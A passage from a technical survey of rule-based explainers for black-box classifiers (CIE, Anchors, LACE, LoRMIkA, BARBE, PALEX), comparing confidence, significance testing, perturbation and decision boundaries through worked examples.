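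The standard remedy is a significance test. Fisher's exact test takes the size of the class as given and computes how likely an unrelated itemset would be to match at least as many of its members. On the loan table from the beginning, "no job, no home" holds for four of the sixteen applicants, and all four are among the six whom the classifier labelled risky. The probability of this happening by chance is

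C(6, 4) / C(16, 4) = 15 / 1820 = 0.008

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With min_conf at 0.5, CIE finds five itemsets with a confidence of 1.0 for the risky class, but the evidence for them differs widely:

| Itemset | Applicants | Confidence | Lower end of 95% interval | Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no job, no home | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.008 |
| missed payment | 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.036 |
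| no home, missed payment | 2 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| no job, missed payment | 1 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.375 |
| no job, no home, missed payment | 1 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.375 |

The search method that Rajapaksha and colleagues took from Geoffrey Webb, called OPUS, applies this test to weed out chance associations.

A program that tries many itemsets also needs a stricter standard for each, since some will pass by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of itemsets tried. Three yes-or-no features allow 26 itemsets, which lowers the limit to 0.0019. None of the five passes, even though "missed payment" and "no job, no home" together reproduce all sixteen labels. On small datasets, the correction removes true rules along with false ones.

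Itemsets can pass more easily in larger datasets, especially when the class is rare. If a program tries 10,000 words, the limit is 0.000005. For a class with a base rate of 2%, a word that occurs in four questions and is right every time passes, because 0.02⁴ is far below the limit. Three questions are not quite enough. "Substance", which was apparently right four times out of four, would pass such a test, but "ribavirin" would not. For the lower income class in Adult, an itemset would have to be right for 45 records without exception.

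One can also check each itemset on data that played no part in finding it. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, set aside part of the data as a calibration set and count the n instances there that satisfy a rule's conditions. If the classifier assigned k of them to the rule's class, the rule's fidelity gets the bounds

k / (n + 1) and (k + 1) / (n + 1)

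One out of one then gives a range from 0.5 to 1.0, and four out of four a range from 0.8 to 1.0. These ranges are narrower than the 95% intervals because their guarantee is weaker. It concerns how well the probabilities match the observed frequencies over many predictions, not the lowest plausible value for a single rule. Experiments on 12 datasets compared mined association rules with Anchors, a method that looks for a short conjunction behind each prediction. Where both had an applicable rule, the lower bound for the classifier's label was higher on average with the mined rules. When instances without an applicable rule counted as zero, Anchors did better.

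### Interactions between features

Suppose a bank's classifier flags a card payment whenever the card and the shop are from different countries. The only countries are France and Spain, and all four combinations are equally common. The item "card from France" has a confidence of 0.5 for flagged payments, because half of the payments with French cards are in Spanish shops. "Shop in Spain" also has a confidence of 0.5, but the pair "card from France, shop in Spain" has a confidence of 1.0.

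The classifier flags a payment if exactly one of the two countries is France, a pattern known as exclusive-or. Each item on its own has a confidence of 0.5 for both classes, and each pair has a confidence of 1.0 for one class. At any min_conf above 0.5, CIE rejects all the single items and its subset condition then discards all the pairs, so it finds no itemsets even though the classifier follows one simple rule.

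Perfect balance is rare in practice, but imbalance helps only partly. If 80% of the cards are French and, independently, 80% of the shops are Spanish, "card from France" and "shop in Spain" each have a confidence of 0.8 for flagged payments. With a min_conf of 0.7, CIE finds their combination. It still misses the other three pairs, because each contains an item with a confidence of 0.2 for the pair's class. The classifier hasn't changed, so CIE's explanation depends on the mix of customers as well as on the classifier.

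The subset condition fails because a relation between an itemset and its extensions runs the other way. Take an itemset I and a feature that it doesn't mention, with the values v₁, v₂ and so on. Each instance with I has exactly one of these values, so both the number of instances with I and the number of those in class C are sums over the values. Dividing one sum by the other gives

confidence(I, C) = sum over v of [n(I, v) / n(I)] × confidence(I and v, C)

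The weights in square brackets add up to 1, so the confidence of an itemset is the weighted average of the confidences of its refinements, which are the itemsets formed by adding each possible value of the feature in turn. In the loan table, six applicants have no job. The two who have a home are not risky, and the four who don't are all risky. The confidence of "no job" is therefore (2/6) × 0 + (4/6) × 1, or 0.67.

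No average can exceed all of its parts, so at least one refinement must be at least as confident as the original itemset. This holds for every feature that the itemset doesn't mention. Wang, He and colleagues (2001), in *Mining Confident Rules Without Support Requirement*, use the property to find all rules above a minimum confidence without setting a minimum support. Their search runs from long rules to short ones:

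1. Start with the confident rules that name a value for every feature.
2. Form candidates that are one condition shorter. Keep a candidate only if, for each feature it leaves out, at least one refinement is confident.
3. Compute the confidences of the remaining candidates in one pass through the data, and discard those below the threshold.
4. Repeat with the surviving rules until none are left or the rules have only one condition.

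This pruning never discards a confident rule, whereas CIE's subset condition can. For the card payments, the search starts with the four pairs, computes confidences of 0.5 for the single items, and returns the pairs. In the loan table, at a threshold of 0.7, it would also find "no job, no home", which CIE misses.

This search requires a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues often found that the rules and candidates took up many times more space than the database, and most of their paper is about arranging them on disk. Starting from full-length rules also brings back the problem of small samples. The Adult dataset has only 24 duplicate rows among 32,561 records, according to YData's profile, so nearly every full-length rule describes one person and has a confidence of 1.0 until one divides the numerical features into ranges. More generally, the averaging property means that one can always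 add a condition without lowering the confidence, until the itemset describes a single record. A search that drops the subset condition therefore needs some other check on rare itemsets. A related paper, *Growing Decision Trees On Support-Less Association*, treats rules with very little support as statistically meaningless and prunes them in a second step.

Even if the subset condition were removed, CIE couldn't express some refinements for text, because its items record only that a word is present. For example, the word "where" splits "stadium" into "stadium with where" and "stadium without where", and CIE has no item for the second. If a classifier generally treats a word one way but treats it differently when a particular second word is present, the more confident refinement may be one that CIE can't express.

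### Prediction and characterisation

Confidence runs from the itemset to the class. It gives the share of women whom the classifier puts in the lower income class, which is 89%. The reverse question is what share of the people in that class are women, and the answer is 39%. Researchers on rule learning call a rule of the form "if these conditions, then this class" discriminative and one of the form "if this class, then these conditions" characteristic. The confidence of the characteristic rule is exactly what CIE calls class support:

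| Itemset and class | Share of the itemset in the class (confidence) | Share of the class with the itemset (class support) |
|---|---|---|
| ribavirin, substance questions | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| service occupation, ≤$50K | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| female, ≤$50K | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| no capital loss, ≤$50K | 0.77 | 0.97 |

A set of itemsets chosen by confidence can therefore identify members of a class reliably but still describe its typical members poorly. For example, the word "Ribavirin" identifies one question as being about substances, but almost none of the other questions about substances contain it.

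*Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules* (Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis, 2024) introduces CEGA, which uses rules in the reverse direction. CEGA applies a local explanation method to many predictions and, for each one, stores the feature values that favoured a class as an itemset with the class label. It then mines association rules from these itemsets and keeps those that lead from a class to conditions. On the German Credit dataset, its rules for bad credit include "purpose = education" with a confidence of 0.993 and "purpose = new car" with 0.987. These are shares of the stored itemsets for bad credit, not of loan applicants, since a loan has only one purpose. CEGA can add a value that the applicant lacks to an itemset if its absence favoured the other class.

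The authors also ran CEGA with the direction reversed to produce discriminative rules, and compared the two versions on 20 datasets. The characteristic rules agreed with the black-box classifier more often than the discriminative rules on 15 datasets and less often on two. CEGA also produced fewer characteristic rules than discriminative ones on every dataset. On Adult, seven characteristic rules had a fidelity of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for 177 discriminative rules.

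This comparison somewhat favours the characteristic rules. The authors tuned the confidence threshold for characteristic rules for fidelity, but fixed the threshold for discriminative rules at 100% to limit their number, which excludes a rule that is right 99% of the time. Both versions predicted labels with a naive Bayes method, which combines evidence from several rules differently from CIE's sum of confidences. The authors didn't ask users which rules they found easier to understand.

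Characteristic rules also have a base-rate problem. "No capital loss" holds for 97% of the people in the lower income class, but it also holds for 95% of everyone, so it barely distinguishes the class. Dividing class support by overall support corrects for this, and the result is again lift. CIE takes class support into account when it selects itemsets for a whole class, because it rewards coverage. But it gives class support no weight in the vote on a single prediction, so "ribavirin", which has no exceptions, counts for more than any word with occasional exceptions, however typical that word is of the class.

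### Why text favours confidence over frequency

None of these objections makes frequency a better guide than confidence, since frequent words seldom tell classes of text apart. The formula for the base rate shows how much a frequency threshold can exclude. Rearranged, it reads

overall support = base rate × class support / confidence

Class support can't exceed 1, so for a class with a base rate of 2%, as in an average TREC class, an itemset with a confidence of at least 0.7 has an overall support of at most 2.9%. A higher minimum support, applied to the whole dataset, would exclude every confident itemset of that class, even a word that occurs in all of its questions. On Adult, the limit for the lower income class is above 100%, so it excludes no itemsets.

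Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that most document topics have several alternative characteristics, each of which appears in only a few documents, so describing a topic takes many rules with low support. *Efficient Mining of High Confidence Association Rules without Support Thresholds* (1999) gives a medical example, unusual combinations of factors that have always caused some disease.

Moradi and Samwald's results fit this argument. When the classifier was a neural network, CIE's fidelity for single predictions on Adult was 0.917, compared with 0.882 for MUSE, which relies on frequent itemsets. The gap was much wider on the TREC questions, where CIE scored 0.925 and MUSE 0.754. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the two methods also combine their rules differently, and Moradi and Samwald had to adapt MUSE to text.

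A minimum count that protects against small samples can also be much lower than a frequency threshold. Four questions out of 6,000 are an overall support of less than 0.1%. A minimum of four matches would remove the words that appeared only once in CIE's data and, if the class does contain 34 questions, keep "substance" and "elements".

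## Other explainers built from high-confidence conjunctions

CIE counts only recorded instances, so it can't gather more evidence about a word that occurs in a single question. Several other explainers also look for conjunctions that nearly always lead to one class, but most create new instances and have the classifier label them. A confidence of 0.95 can therefore be measured over the whole dataset, over the recorded instances closest to one applicant, or over artificial variants of that applicant.

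### Precision in Anchors

Anchors explains a prediction with a single conjunction, called the anchor. When the anchor holds, the prediction almost always stays the same, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed the method in *Anchors* as an alternative to their own LIME, because readers can't tell which other instances LIME's linear explanations apply to. If LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in one film review, a reader may wrongly expect the word to have a positive effect in another. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a neural network labelled positive, the anchor is "not, bad", so the explanation applies only to texts that contain both words.

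Let f be the classifier, x the instance and A a conjunction that holds for x. The method needs a perturbation distribution D, which is a procedure for generating variants of x. D(z | A) generates only variants z that satisfy A. The precision of A is

prec(A) = E[1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0], with z drawn from D(z | A)

The precision of a conjunction A is the expected share of variants satisfying A that keep the original label. A is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. The coverage of A is the probability that a variant drawn from the unrestricted distribution D satisfies A.

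Precision has the same form as confidence, but its value depends on D. For text, Anchors keeps the words in A and replaces others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For images, it keeps some segments and superimposes another image on the rest. For tables, it fixes the features in A and copies all the other features from one random row of a validation dataset.

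On the loan table, precision and confidence can differ. Suppose the sixteen rows serve as the validation dataset and the instance is applicant 14, who has a job, a home and a missed payment. To estimate the precision of "missed payment", Anchors draws a row, keeps its values for job and home, and sets the missed payment to "yes". Fourteen of the rows produce combinations that the classifier is known to label risky. Rows 9 and 10 produce an applicant with a home and a missed payment but no job, the one combination missing from the table. The precision is 1.00 if the classifier labels this applicant risky, and 14/16, or 0.875, if it labels the applicant safe. In the second case, "missed payment" is not an anchor, even though its confidence is 1.00, but "job, missed payment" would still qualify, with a precision of 1.00. CIE would give the same explanation in both cases because it never obtains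 the missing label.

Precision also depends on base rates. On tabular data, the precision of a conjunction with no conditions is the share of validation rows that have the same label as x. If a class has a base rate above 0.95, the empty conjunction already meets the definition of an anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by training their tabular classifiers on balanced versions of the datasets. One of their anchors on Adult is "no capital gain or loss, never married", for the lower income class.

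### How Anchors samples and searches

Because it can't compute precision exactly for an arbitrary classifier, Anchors estimates it from samples and requires

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is 0.05 in the paper. If every sampled variant keeps the label, 59 of them are enough to put the lower end of a simple one-sided 95% interval above 0.95, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Anchors can generate 59 variants even for a word that occurs only once in the data. This removes the small-sample problem that affects CIE, but the guarantee covers only the variants that D generates, not real instances the classifier will meet later.

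Comparing many conjunctions takes many more samples. To reduce the number, Ribeiro and colleagues treat the comparison as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to identify the best of several slot machines with as few pulls as possible. Each candidate conjunction is a machine, and each pull generates one variant, returning 1 if the variant keeps the label and 0 if it doesn't. An existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, repeatedly samples two candidates: the one with the highest estimated precision and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first candidate is then at most ε less precise than the best one. The paper sets ε to 0.1.

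A forerunner of the method, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), compared candidates with Hoeffding bounds, which are simpler but wide when the precision is close to 1. If all variants keep the label, Hoeffding's inequality requires

ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 599

variants to establish a precision of 0.95, about ten times as many as the calculation above. The bounds in KL-LUCB are much tighter in this range, which is where anchors lie, although comparing several candidates at once raises both numbers.

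The full search is a beam search, which means that it keeps several candidates at each length instead of one:

1. Start with the empty conjunction.
2. Extend each current candidate by one condition that holds for x. Discard any extension whose coverage doesn't exceed that of the best anchor found so far.
3. Use KL-LUCB to keep the B most precise candidates. The paper sets B to 10.
4. Sample each of these until it is clear whether its precision is above or below τ. Of those above it, remember the one with the widest coverage.
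5. Return to step 2 until no candidates remain.

Step 2 never discards a better anchor, because adding a condition can't increase coverage, just as it can't increase support. The search always finds some anchor, since the conjunction of all the features of x qualifies, though that anchor is of little use. Each explanation in the paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

Unlike CIE, Anchors doesn't require each part of a conjunction to be precise. In the earlier example of card payments, CIE discards "card from France" and "shop in Spain" because each is right only half the time, but Anchors keeps both in the beam and finds the pair at the next length. Anchors can still miss the pair if there are many features. With 48 irrelevant features added, all 50 single conditions have a precision of 0.5, and an arbitrarily chosen beam of ten has a 64% chance of leaving out both relevant ones.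 The search would then end with a longer conjunction that includes irrelevant conditions.

To summarize a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues select a fixed number of anchors that together cover as many validation instances as possible. At each step, they add the anchor that covers the most new instances. Coverage has diminishing returns, so this greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, whereas CIE's class-wise selection has no such guarantee.

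### Anchors on text

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) examines what Anchors selects from a text and points out that the default code looks for the shortest anchor, not the one with the widest coverage. Coverage can take a lot of computation, and often no corpus is available when someone needs an explanation. Shorter anchors tend to have wider coverage, so length serves as a substitute. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) adds that the official code perturbs text differently from the original Anchors paper. A precision of 0.95 from the code is therefore not quite the precision defined in that paper.

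Lopardo and his co-authors replaced the bandit with an exhaustive search, which separates the effect of the definition from the effect of the search. The effect of the definition can be worked out by hand for a linear classifier. Suppose it predicts "positive" if the weights of the words in a text sum to more than a threshold, and the perturbation deletes each word outside the anchor with a probability of one half. Suppose also that an anchor contains a word with weight a but not a word with a larger weight b, and we swap the two. If the perturbation keeps the word outside the anchor, the sum includes a + b either way. If it deletes that word, the sum includes only a before the swap and only b after it. The swap therefore never lowers the precision, so for a given length, the words with the largest weights make the most precise anchor.

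In this case, Anchors recovers what the classifier uses, and a word's frequency in the corpus has no direct effect. CIE could assign high confidence to a word with zero weight if it usually appears with words that have large weights.

An anchor still allows exceptions. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) interprets precision as a robustness probability, the chance that a perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged. Its explanations guarantee that the prediction stays the same under every perturbation in a defined set. The method can also add words to an existing anchor until the anchor provides this guarantee.

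*MAnchors* (2025) aims to speed up the search by reusing and transforming rules from earlier explanations instead of starting afresh for every input. It still looks for the conjunction with the widest coverage among those that reach the precision threshold with high probability.

### Mining rules near one instance

Anchors returns one conjunction even if several would each be enough, whereas explainers based on association rules can return all of them. These explainers usually collect instances that resemble x, label them with the classifier, and mine the labelled instances for rules.

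LACE, which Pastor presents in her thesis, mines only recorded instances. It takes the K training instances nearest to x and trains an associative classifier called L3 on the labels that the black box gives them. L3 mines rules above a minimum support and a minimum confidence, as CBA does, but prunes fewer of them. It removes rules that misclassify training instances and keeps rules that classify none, in case they are useful later. If two rules have the same confidence and support, it prefers the longer one. LACE reports the rules whose conditions hold for x. For one prediction on the artificial dataset monk-1, it found two rules, "a = 3, b = 3" and "e = 1", both leading to class 1.

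LACE then scores each feature value and each reported conjunction S by what happens without it:

difference(S) = f(c | x) − F(c | x without S)

Here f(c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c. To compute F, LACE keeps the other features of x, replaces those in S with values drawn from the data, and averages the classifier's probabilities. Anchors instead keeps the conjunction and replaces the other features. Precision therefore shows whether a conjunction is sufficient for the prediction, while LACE's difference shows how much the prediction depends on it. For applicant 14, replacing the missed payment with values from the loan table gives "yes" in 3 of 16 cases. If the classifier's probabilities are all 0 or 1, the probability of risky falls from 1 to 0.19, a difference of 0.81.

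The same measure helps to set K. Pastor assumes that removing the reported conjunctions together should have about the same effect as removing every feature, and LACE tries other values of K until the two effects are close. The assumption can fail when the remaining features favour another class. Removing every feature of applicant 14 lowers the probability by 0.625, to the base rate of 0.375, while removing the missed payment alone lowers it by 0.81. The gap of 0.19 would count against the neighbourhood, even though "missed payment" is never wrong in the table.

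LoRMIkA, the method of Rajapaksha and colleagues, combines real neighbours with generated ones. It looks for at least 40 similar training instances from each class and limits how many any class can contribute. Half of the generated instances are random points between two neighbours x and y:

new instance = x + α(y − x), with α between 0 and 1

The other half start from one neighbour and add a random fraction, between 0.5 and 1, of the difference between two others, so they can lie outside the range of the real neighbours. LoRMIkA copies all of a new instance's categorical values from whichever parent is most similar to the instance being explained. Every generated person therefore has a combination of occupation and marital status that some recorded person has, but the copied occupation may come with an implausible number of working hours.

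From this mixture, LoRMIkA finds the k best rules by confidence, lift, leverage, coverage or support, whichever the user chooses. Besides applying Fisher's test, the OPUS search corrects confidence for small counts with an m-estimate. In its usual form, this is

(count(itemset and class) + m × base rate) / (count(itemset) + m)

With m = 2, an itemset for the risky class that matches only one row of the loan table, and is correct there, scores 0.58 instead of 1.00. One that matches four rows and is correct on all of them scores 0.79.

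LoRMIkA sorts its rules into four types according to whether their conditions hold for x and whether they lead to the predicted class. For applicant 14, whom the classifier labelled risky, the types would look like this:

| | Leads to risky | Leads to safe |
|---|---|---|
| Holds for applicant 14 | missed payment | job |
| Doesn't hold | no job, no home | home, no missed payment |

The rule at the bottom right suggests what would have to change for a different decision. Anchors provides only the top-left type of rule. CIE provides both types in the top row because its explanations include itemsets for competing classes.

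A neighbourhood also has its own base rate, so confidence is no easier to interpret on its own there than in a whole dataset. Rajapaksha and colleagues explain why a random forest rated a defendant in the COMPAS data as highly likely to reoffend, and one of their rules has a confidence of 0.93 and a lift of 1.22. Dividing the confidence by the lift shows that about 76% of the instances in this neighbourhood had the label that the rule predicts.

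BARBE uses only artificial neighbours of x. In *Explaining Decisions of Black-box Models using BARBE*, Motallebi, Anik and Zaïane divide numerical features into ranges, change the values of x at random, and label the results with the classifier. For text, they delete random words. They then train SigDirect, an associative classifier that selects rules by Fisher's test and needs no thresholds for support or confidence. BARBE reports every rule that applies to x, with its support, confidence and p-value. It ranks features by the total support of the applicable rules that contain them.

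A rule can be significant without having high confidence. A classifier labelled the sentence "A movie where tensions build and conflicts arise" negative. BARBE's rules for this sentence include "conflicts, arise" and "tensions" for the negative class, but also "build" for the positive class with a confidence of only 31%. Such a rule can be informative if an even smaller share of the sentence's variants without "build" are positive.

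Significance is also harder to interpret when an explainer can generate any number of instances. Suppose half of the variants contain a word, 53% of these are positive, and 50% of all variants are positive. With 200 variants, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.24. With 5,000, the largest number in BARBE's experiments, it gives about 0.00001, although the word makes just as little difference. The test protects against chance on a fixed dataset, but an explainer that generates its own data also needs a minimum effect size.

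PALEX, short for Pattern Aided Local Explanation, uses real data to guide the generation of artificial neighbours. Besides the classifier and the instance, it takes a set of frequent patterns that summarise the training data, and uses them to generate synthetic instances near x. It then looks for contrast patterns, itemsets that are much more common in one class than in the others. The usual measure of contrast is the growth ratio, the support of an itemset within one class divided by its support outside that class. It determines the confidence once the base rate is known:

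confidence / (1 − confidence) = growth ratio × base rate / (1 − base rate)

On the loan table, "no job" holds for 4 of the 6 risky applicants and 2 of the 10 safe ones, a growth ratio of 3.3. Multiplying this by the odds of risky to safe applicants, 6 to 10, gives odds of 2 to 1, or a confidence of 0.67. In a class with a base rate of 2%, the same growth ratio would give a confidence of only 0.06. A threshold on the growth ratio therefore treats rare and common classes alike, unlike min_conf. Motallebi and colleagues criticise PALEX because the user must set minimums for both support and growth ratio, and because it needs the classifier's probabilities, whereas BARBE needs only labels.

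| Method | Instances it counts | How it selects conjunctions | What it returns for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIE | all recorded instances | confidence of the itemset and all its subsets | several, including some for other classes |
| Anchors | variants of the instance | precision of at least 0.95 with high probability, then coverage or shortness | one |
| LACE | K nearest recorded instances | support and confidence, then pruning by L3 | one or more, with their union |
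| LoRMIkA | recorded neighbours and mixtures of them | k best by a chosen measure, with Fisher's test | several, of four types |
| BARBE | perturbed copies of the instance | Fisher's test | several, including some for other classes |
| PALEX | synthetic neighbours guided by frequent patterns | support and growth ratio | several |

### Real or generated instances

Moradi and Samwald object to random perturbation because it can produce combinations of feature values that no record contains. They write that CIE "only considers real samples". Pastor similarly explains that LACE mines real neighbours so that the local model learns only from combinations that exist.

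Motallebi and colleagues reply that the training data may not be available to whoever needs the explanation, and that there may be too few real instances near x. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 combinations, so a dataset the size of Adult, with 48,842 records, could contain at most 4.7% of them. The K nearest instances may then differ from x in many features and so reveal little about how the classifier behaves near x. Pastor accepts that LACE has to use generated neighbours if the training data isn't available. CIE avoids the shortage by counting over the whole dataset, but its confidences describe the classifier's average behaviour and may not hold near x.

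Correlated features also tend to occur together in real data. Nearly everyone recorded as a husband in the Adult dataset is also recorded as male, so "husband" and the pair "husband, male" hold for almost the same instances and have almost the same confidence. Counting instances therefore can't show whether the classifier would treat a husband recorded as female differently. The classifier's label for an artificial record with that odd combination would show this.

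To explain why a network recognised a beagle in a photograph, Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and placed them over other pictures, an approach they call "admittedly bizarre". The network still predicted "beagle" for dogs that were under water or had human bodies, which ordinary photographs would not have revealed. However, the researchers list realistic perturbation as an open problem for their method and warn that image explanations of this kind don't allow comparisons between images.

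The objection to random perturbation also applies to these methods, to different degrees. For tabular data, Anchors copies the free features from a single real row, so it preserves the correlations among them and breaks only their correlations with the fixed features. BARBE changes features without this safeguard. Motallebi and colleagues criticise LIME for generating many empty sentences, but BARBE also perturbs text by deleting random words. LACE depends on artificial instances to score its conjunctions. It mined "missed payment" from real applicants, but to score "job" for applicant 14, it would need the classifier's label for the missing combination.

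Several projects have tried to make generated instances more realistic. *GANchors* (2019) uses generative models to produce the image variants for Anchors, so that they look more like the classifier's training data. In *Improving the quality of explanations with local embedding perturbations*, Jia, Bailey and colleagues (2019) argue that the choice of neighbours considerably affects an explanation's quality. They propose a constraint based on local intrinsic dimensionality, the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a point. For example, if the data near an instance lie close to a curve, neighbours scattered in every direction would mostly fall away from the data.

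*CFIRE* (2025) describes a whole class by combining local explanations from another explainer. It uses them to find sets of features that are often important together, computes a range of values for each feature, and joins the ranges into a conjunction. The class is described by a list of these conjunctions, any one of which is enough for the class to apply. If the local explanations come from a method that perturbs instances, unrealistic variants can still influence which features CFIRE treats as important.

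CFIRE also reduces the kind of repetition that distorts CIE's vote. Every subset of a frequent set is also frequent, so CFIRE considers only closed sets, whose support falls if any item is added. This loses no information, because every omitted set has the same support as a larger set in the list. Among the seven risky itemsets that CIE finds on the loan table with min_conf at 0.5, "no job, missed payment" is not closed. It holds only for applicant 16, who also has no home, so "no job, no home, missed payment" has the same support. A closed list would omit the pair but keep the other six, so CIE's vote would still count some of the same evidence more than once.

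## What a confident conjunction says about a decision boundary

Moradi and Samwald write that "in every subspace confident itemsets specify decision boundaries of a class". They don't derive this claim, but one can reconstruct the reasoning in four steps:

1. If an itemset has high confidence for a class, the classifier assigned nearly all recorded instances with that itemset to the class.
2. The itemset therefore marks out a part of the feature space that belongs to the class.
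3. A decision boundary is the border between parts that belong to different classes.
4. The confident itemsets of all classes together therefore show where the boundary runs.

Steps 1 and 3 are true by definition. Step 2 is true only if the recorded instances are representative of all other inputs that satisfy the itemset. Step 4 is true only if the itemsets leave no gaps near the boundary. Both conditions can fail even when an explanation reproduces most of the classifier's labels.

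### Conjunctions as boxes

With numerical features, each item limits one feature to a range. One item defines a strip, two define a rectangle, and an itemset of any size defines a box with sides parallel to the axes. The box extends over the full range of every feature that the itemset doesn't restrict. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) also treats anchors as boxes around an instance. For text, each word is a yes-or-no feature, and the box "where, stadium" contains every possible question with both words.

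If the confidence of an itemset is 1 over all possible inputs, its box lies inside one decision region. The boundary may touch the box but can't pass through it. If the confidence is lower, the box contains inputs from more than one region, so the boundary passes through it, but the confidence doesn't determine where. In the Adult data, a capital gain of at least $1,001 has a confidence of 0.625 for the higher income class. The network's prediction may change at $5,000 for most people, or at different amounts depending on age and education. The $1,001 threshold comes from the ranges the user chose, not from the network.

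A conjunction can therefore describe the interior of a region, but locating the boundary requires comparing boxes of different classes. If two boxes of different classes each have a confidence of 1 over all inputs, every path from one to the other crosses the boundary. If the boxes share a side, the boundary runs along that side. This happens when a classifier's predicted class changes at a fixed value of one feature, as a decision tree's does, and the user has set a range limit at exactly that value. If there is a gap between the boxes, the boundary can be anywhere in it.

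CIE measures confidence only over recorded instances, so even a confidence of 1 doesn't guarantee that the box lies entirely in one region. If the classifier would label the one combination missing from the loan table as "safe", the boundary passes through the box "missed payment", even though that box has a confidence of 1.

### A diagonal boundary

In a simple example, a classifier takes two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and assigns class 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and class 0 otherwise. The boundary is a diagonal of the unit square. The data cover the square evenly, the user divides each feature into ten equal ranges, and min_conf is 0.7.

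If x₁ has the value t, the classifier assigns class 1 for every x₂ from 1 − t to 1, which is a share t of the possible values. Averaging over a range of x₁ gives

confidence(range, class 1) = midpoint of the range

confidence(range, class 0) = 1 − midpoint of the range

The range from 0.6 to 0.7 has a confidence of 0.65 for class 1 and fails, while the range from 0.7 to 0.8 has a confidence of 0.75 and passes. CIE therefore keeps the three ranges of x₁ above 0.7 for class 1 and the three below 0.3 for class 0, and does the same for x₂. It then pairs ranges of x₁ with ranges of x₂. Class 1 has nine pairs with both features above 0.7, each with a confidence of 1 because the features sum to at least 1.4. Class 0 has nine pairs with both features below 0.3, also with a confidence of 1.

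The vote then labels the square as follows:

| Part of the square | Share of the area | Itemsets that match | Label from the vote | Area with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both features above 0.7 | 9% | class 1 | 1 | 0% |
| one above 0.7, one from 0.3 to 0.7 | 24% | class 1 | 1 | 0% |
| both features below 0.3 | 9% | class 0 | 0 | 0% |
| one below 0.3, one from 0.3 to 0.7 | 24% | class 0 | 0 | 0% |
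| one above 0.7, one below 0.3 | 18% | both classes | the higher confidence | 3% |
| both from 0.3 to 0.7 | 16% | none | default class | 8% |

No itemset covers the central square, which contains four of the ten cells that the diagonal crosses. A default class is right for half of the square's area.

In the two corners where itemsets of both classes match, class 1 wins if m₁ > 1 − m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the midpoints of the two ranges. Six of the nine cells in each corner get the right label. The diagonal cuts the other three in half, so either label is right for half of each cell, and the two scores tie. In total, the errors cover 11% of the area, so the fidelity is 89%. The best possible labelling of the hundred cells would reach 95%.

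No single itemset describes the diagonal. The pairs form two blocks in opposite corners of the square, and a reader can conclude only that the boundary passes somewhere between them. The strip with x₁ from 0.7 to 0.8 has a confidence of 0.75 because the boundary cuts off its lowest quarter. A classifier that put the top quarter in class 0 instead would give the strip the same confidence.

The vote comes much closer to the boundary because the condition m₁ > 1 − m₂ is the same as m₁ + m₂ > 1, which is the classifier's rule applied to midpoints. The vote works as a weighted sum of items, much like the linear explanations that CIE is meant to improve on. It succeeds in the corners because it adds up itemsets that the boundary crosses.

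For the same reason, a stricter threshold makes the approximation worse:

| min_conf | Area without any itemset | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 95% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 67% |

As min_conf rises, each itemset becomes more reliable, but the itemsets lie farther from the boundary. Finer ranges help little. At a min_conf of 0.7, they remove the errors in the corners but leave the central square uncovered, so fidelity can't exceed 92%. Dropping CIE's subset condition would help more, since twelve of the sixteen cells in the centre have a confidence of 1 for one class.

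Even a method free to choose its own boxes needs many of them for a diagonal. If every box must lie entirely in class 1, the best k boxes leave

1 / (2(k + 1))

of the square uncovered on that side. One box leaves 25%, nine leave 5%, and 49 leave 1%. A linear explanation needs two weights and a constant.

Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, found the same difficulty when they plotted how Anchors and two explainers based on decision trees, LORE and EXPLAN, approximate a linear boundary. They call the explanations overcomplicated and unintuitive. LUX also builds a decision tree but allows oblique conditions, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. One such condition would describe the diagonal exactly, but it would not be an item in CIE's sense.

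### Prediction and dependence

A different problem arises when features are correlated. Suppose a classifier reads only the yes-or-no feature A and assigns class 1 whenever A is "yes". Another feature, B, has the same value as A in 95% of the records. Half of the records have A = yes, and mismatches are equally common in both directions. Then

share of class 1 among records with B = yes: 0.95

share of records whose label changes if only B changes: 0

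The upper figure is the confidence of "B = yes", and it correctly describes the data. Someone who knows only B can predict the classifier's label correctly 95% of the time. The lower figure shows that the classifier's function does not depend on B at all.

The box "B = yes" contains two inputs, one with A = yes and one with A = no. The boundary runs between them, so half of the possible inputs in the box belong to class 0. The confidence is high only because few records have B = yes and A = no.

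CIE would list "A = yes" with a confidence of 1.00, "B = yes" with 0.95, and the pair with 1.00. Its fidelity would be perfect, because if A is "yes" and B is "no", class 1 wins by 1.00 to 0.95. But suppose the data contain a third feature, C, that always equals B. For the same record, class 0 now gets 0.95 each from "B = no", "C = no" and their pair, a total of 2.85, and wins. CIE's fidelity falls to 95%, and the records it gets wrong are exactly those that could show that only A matters.

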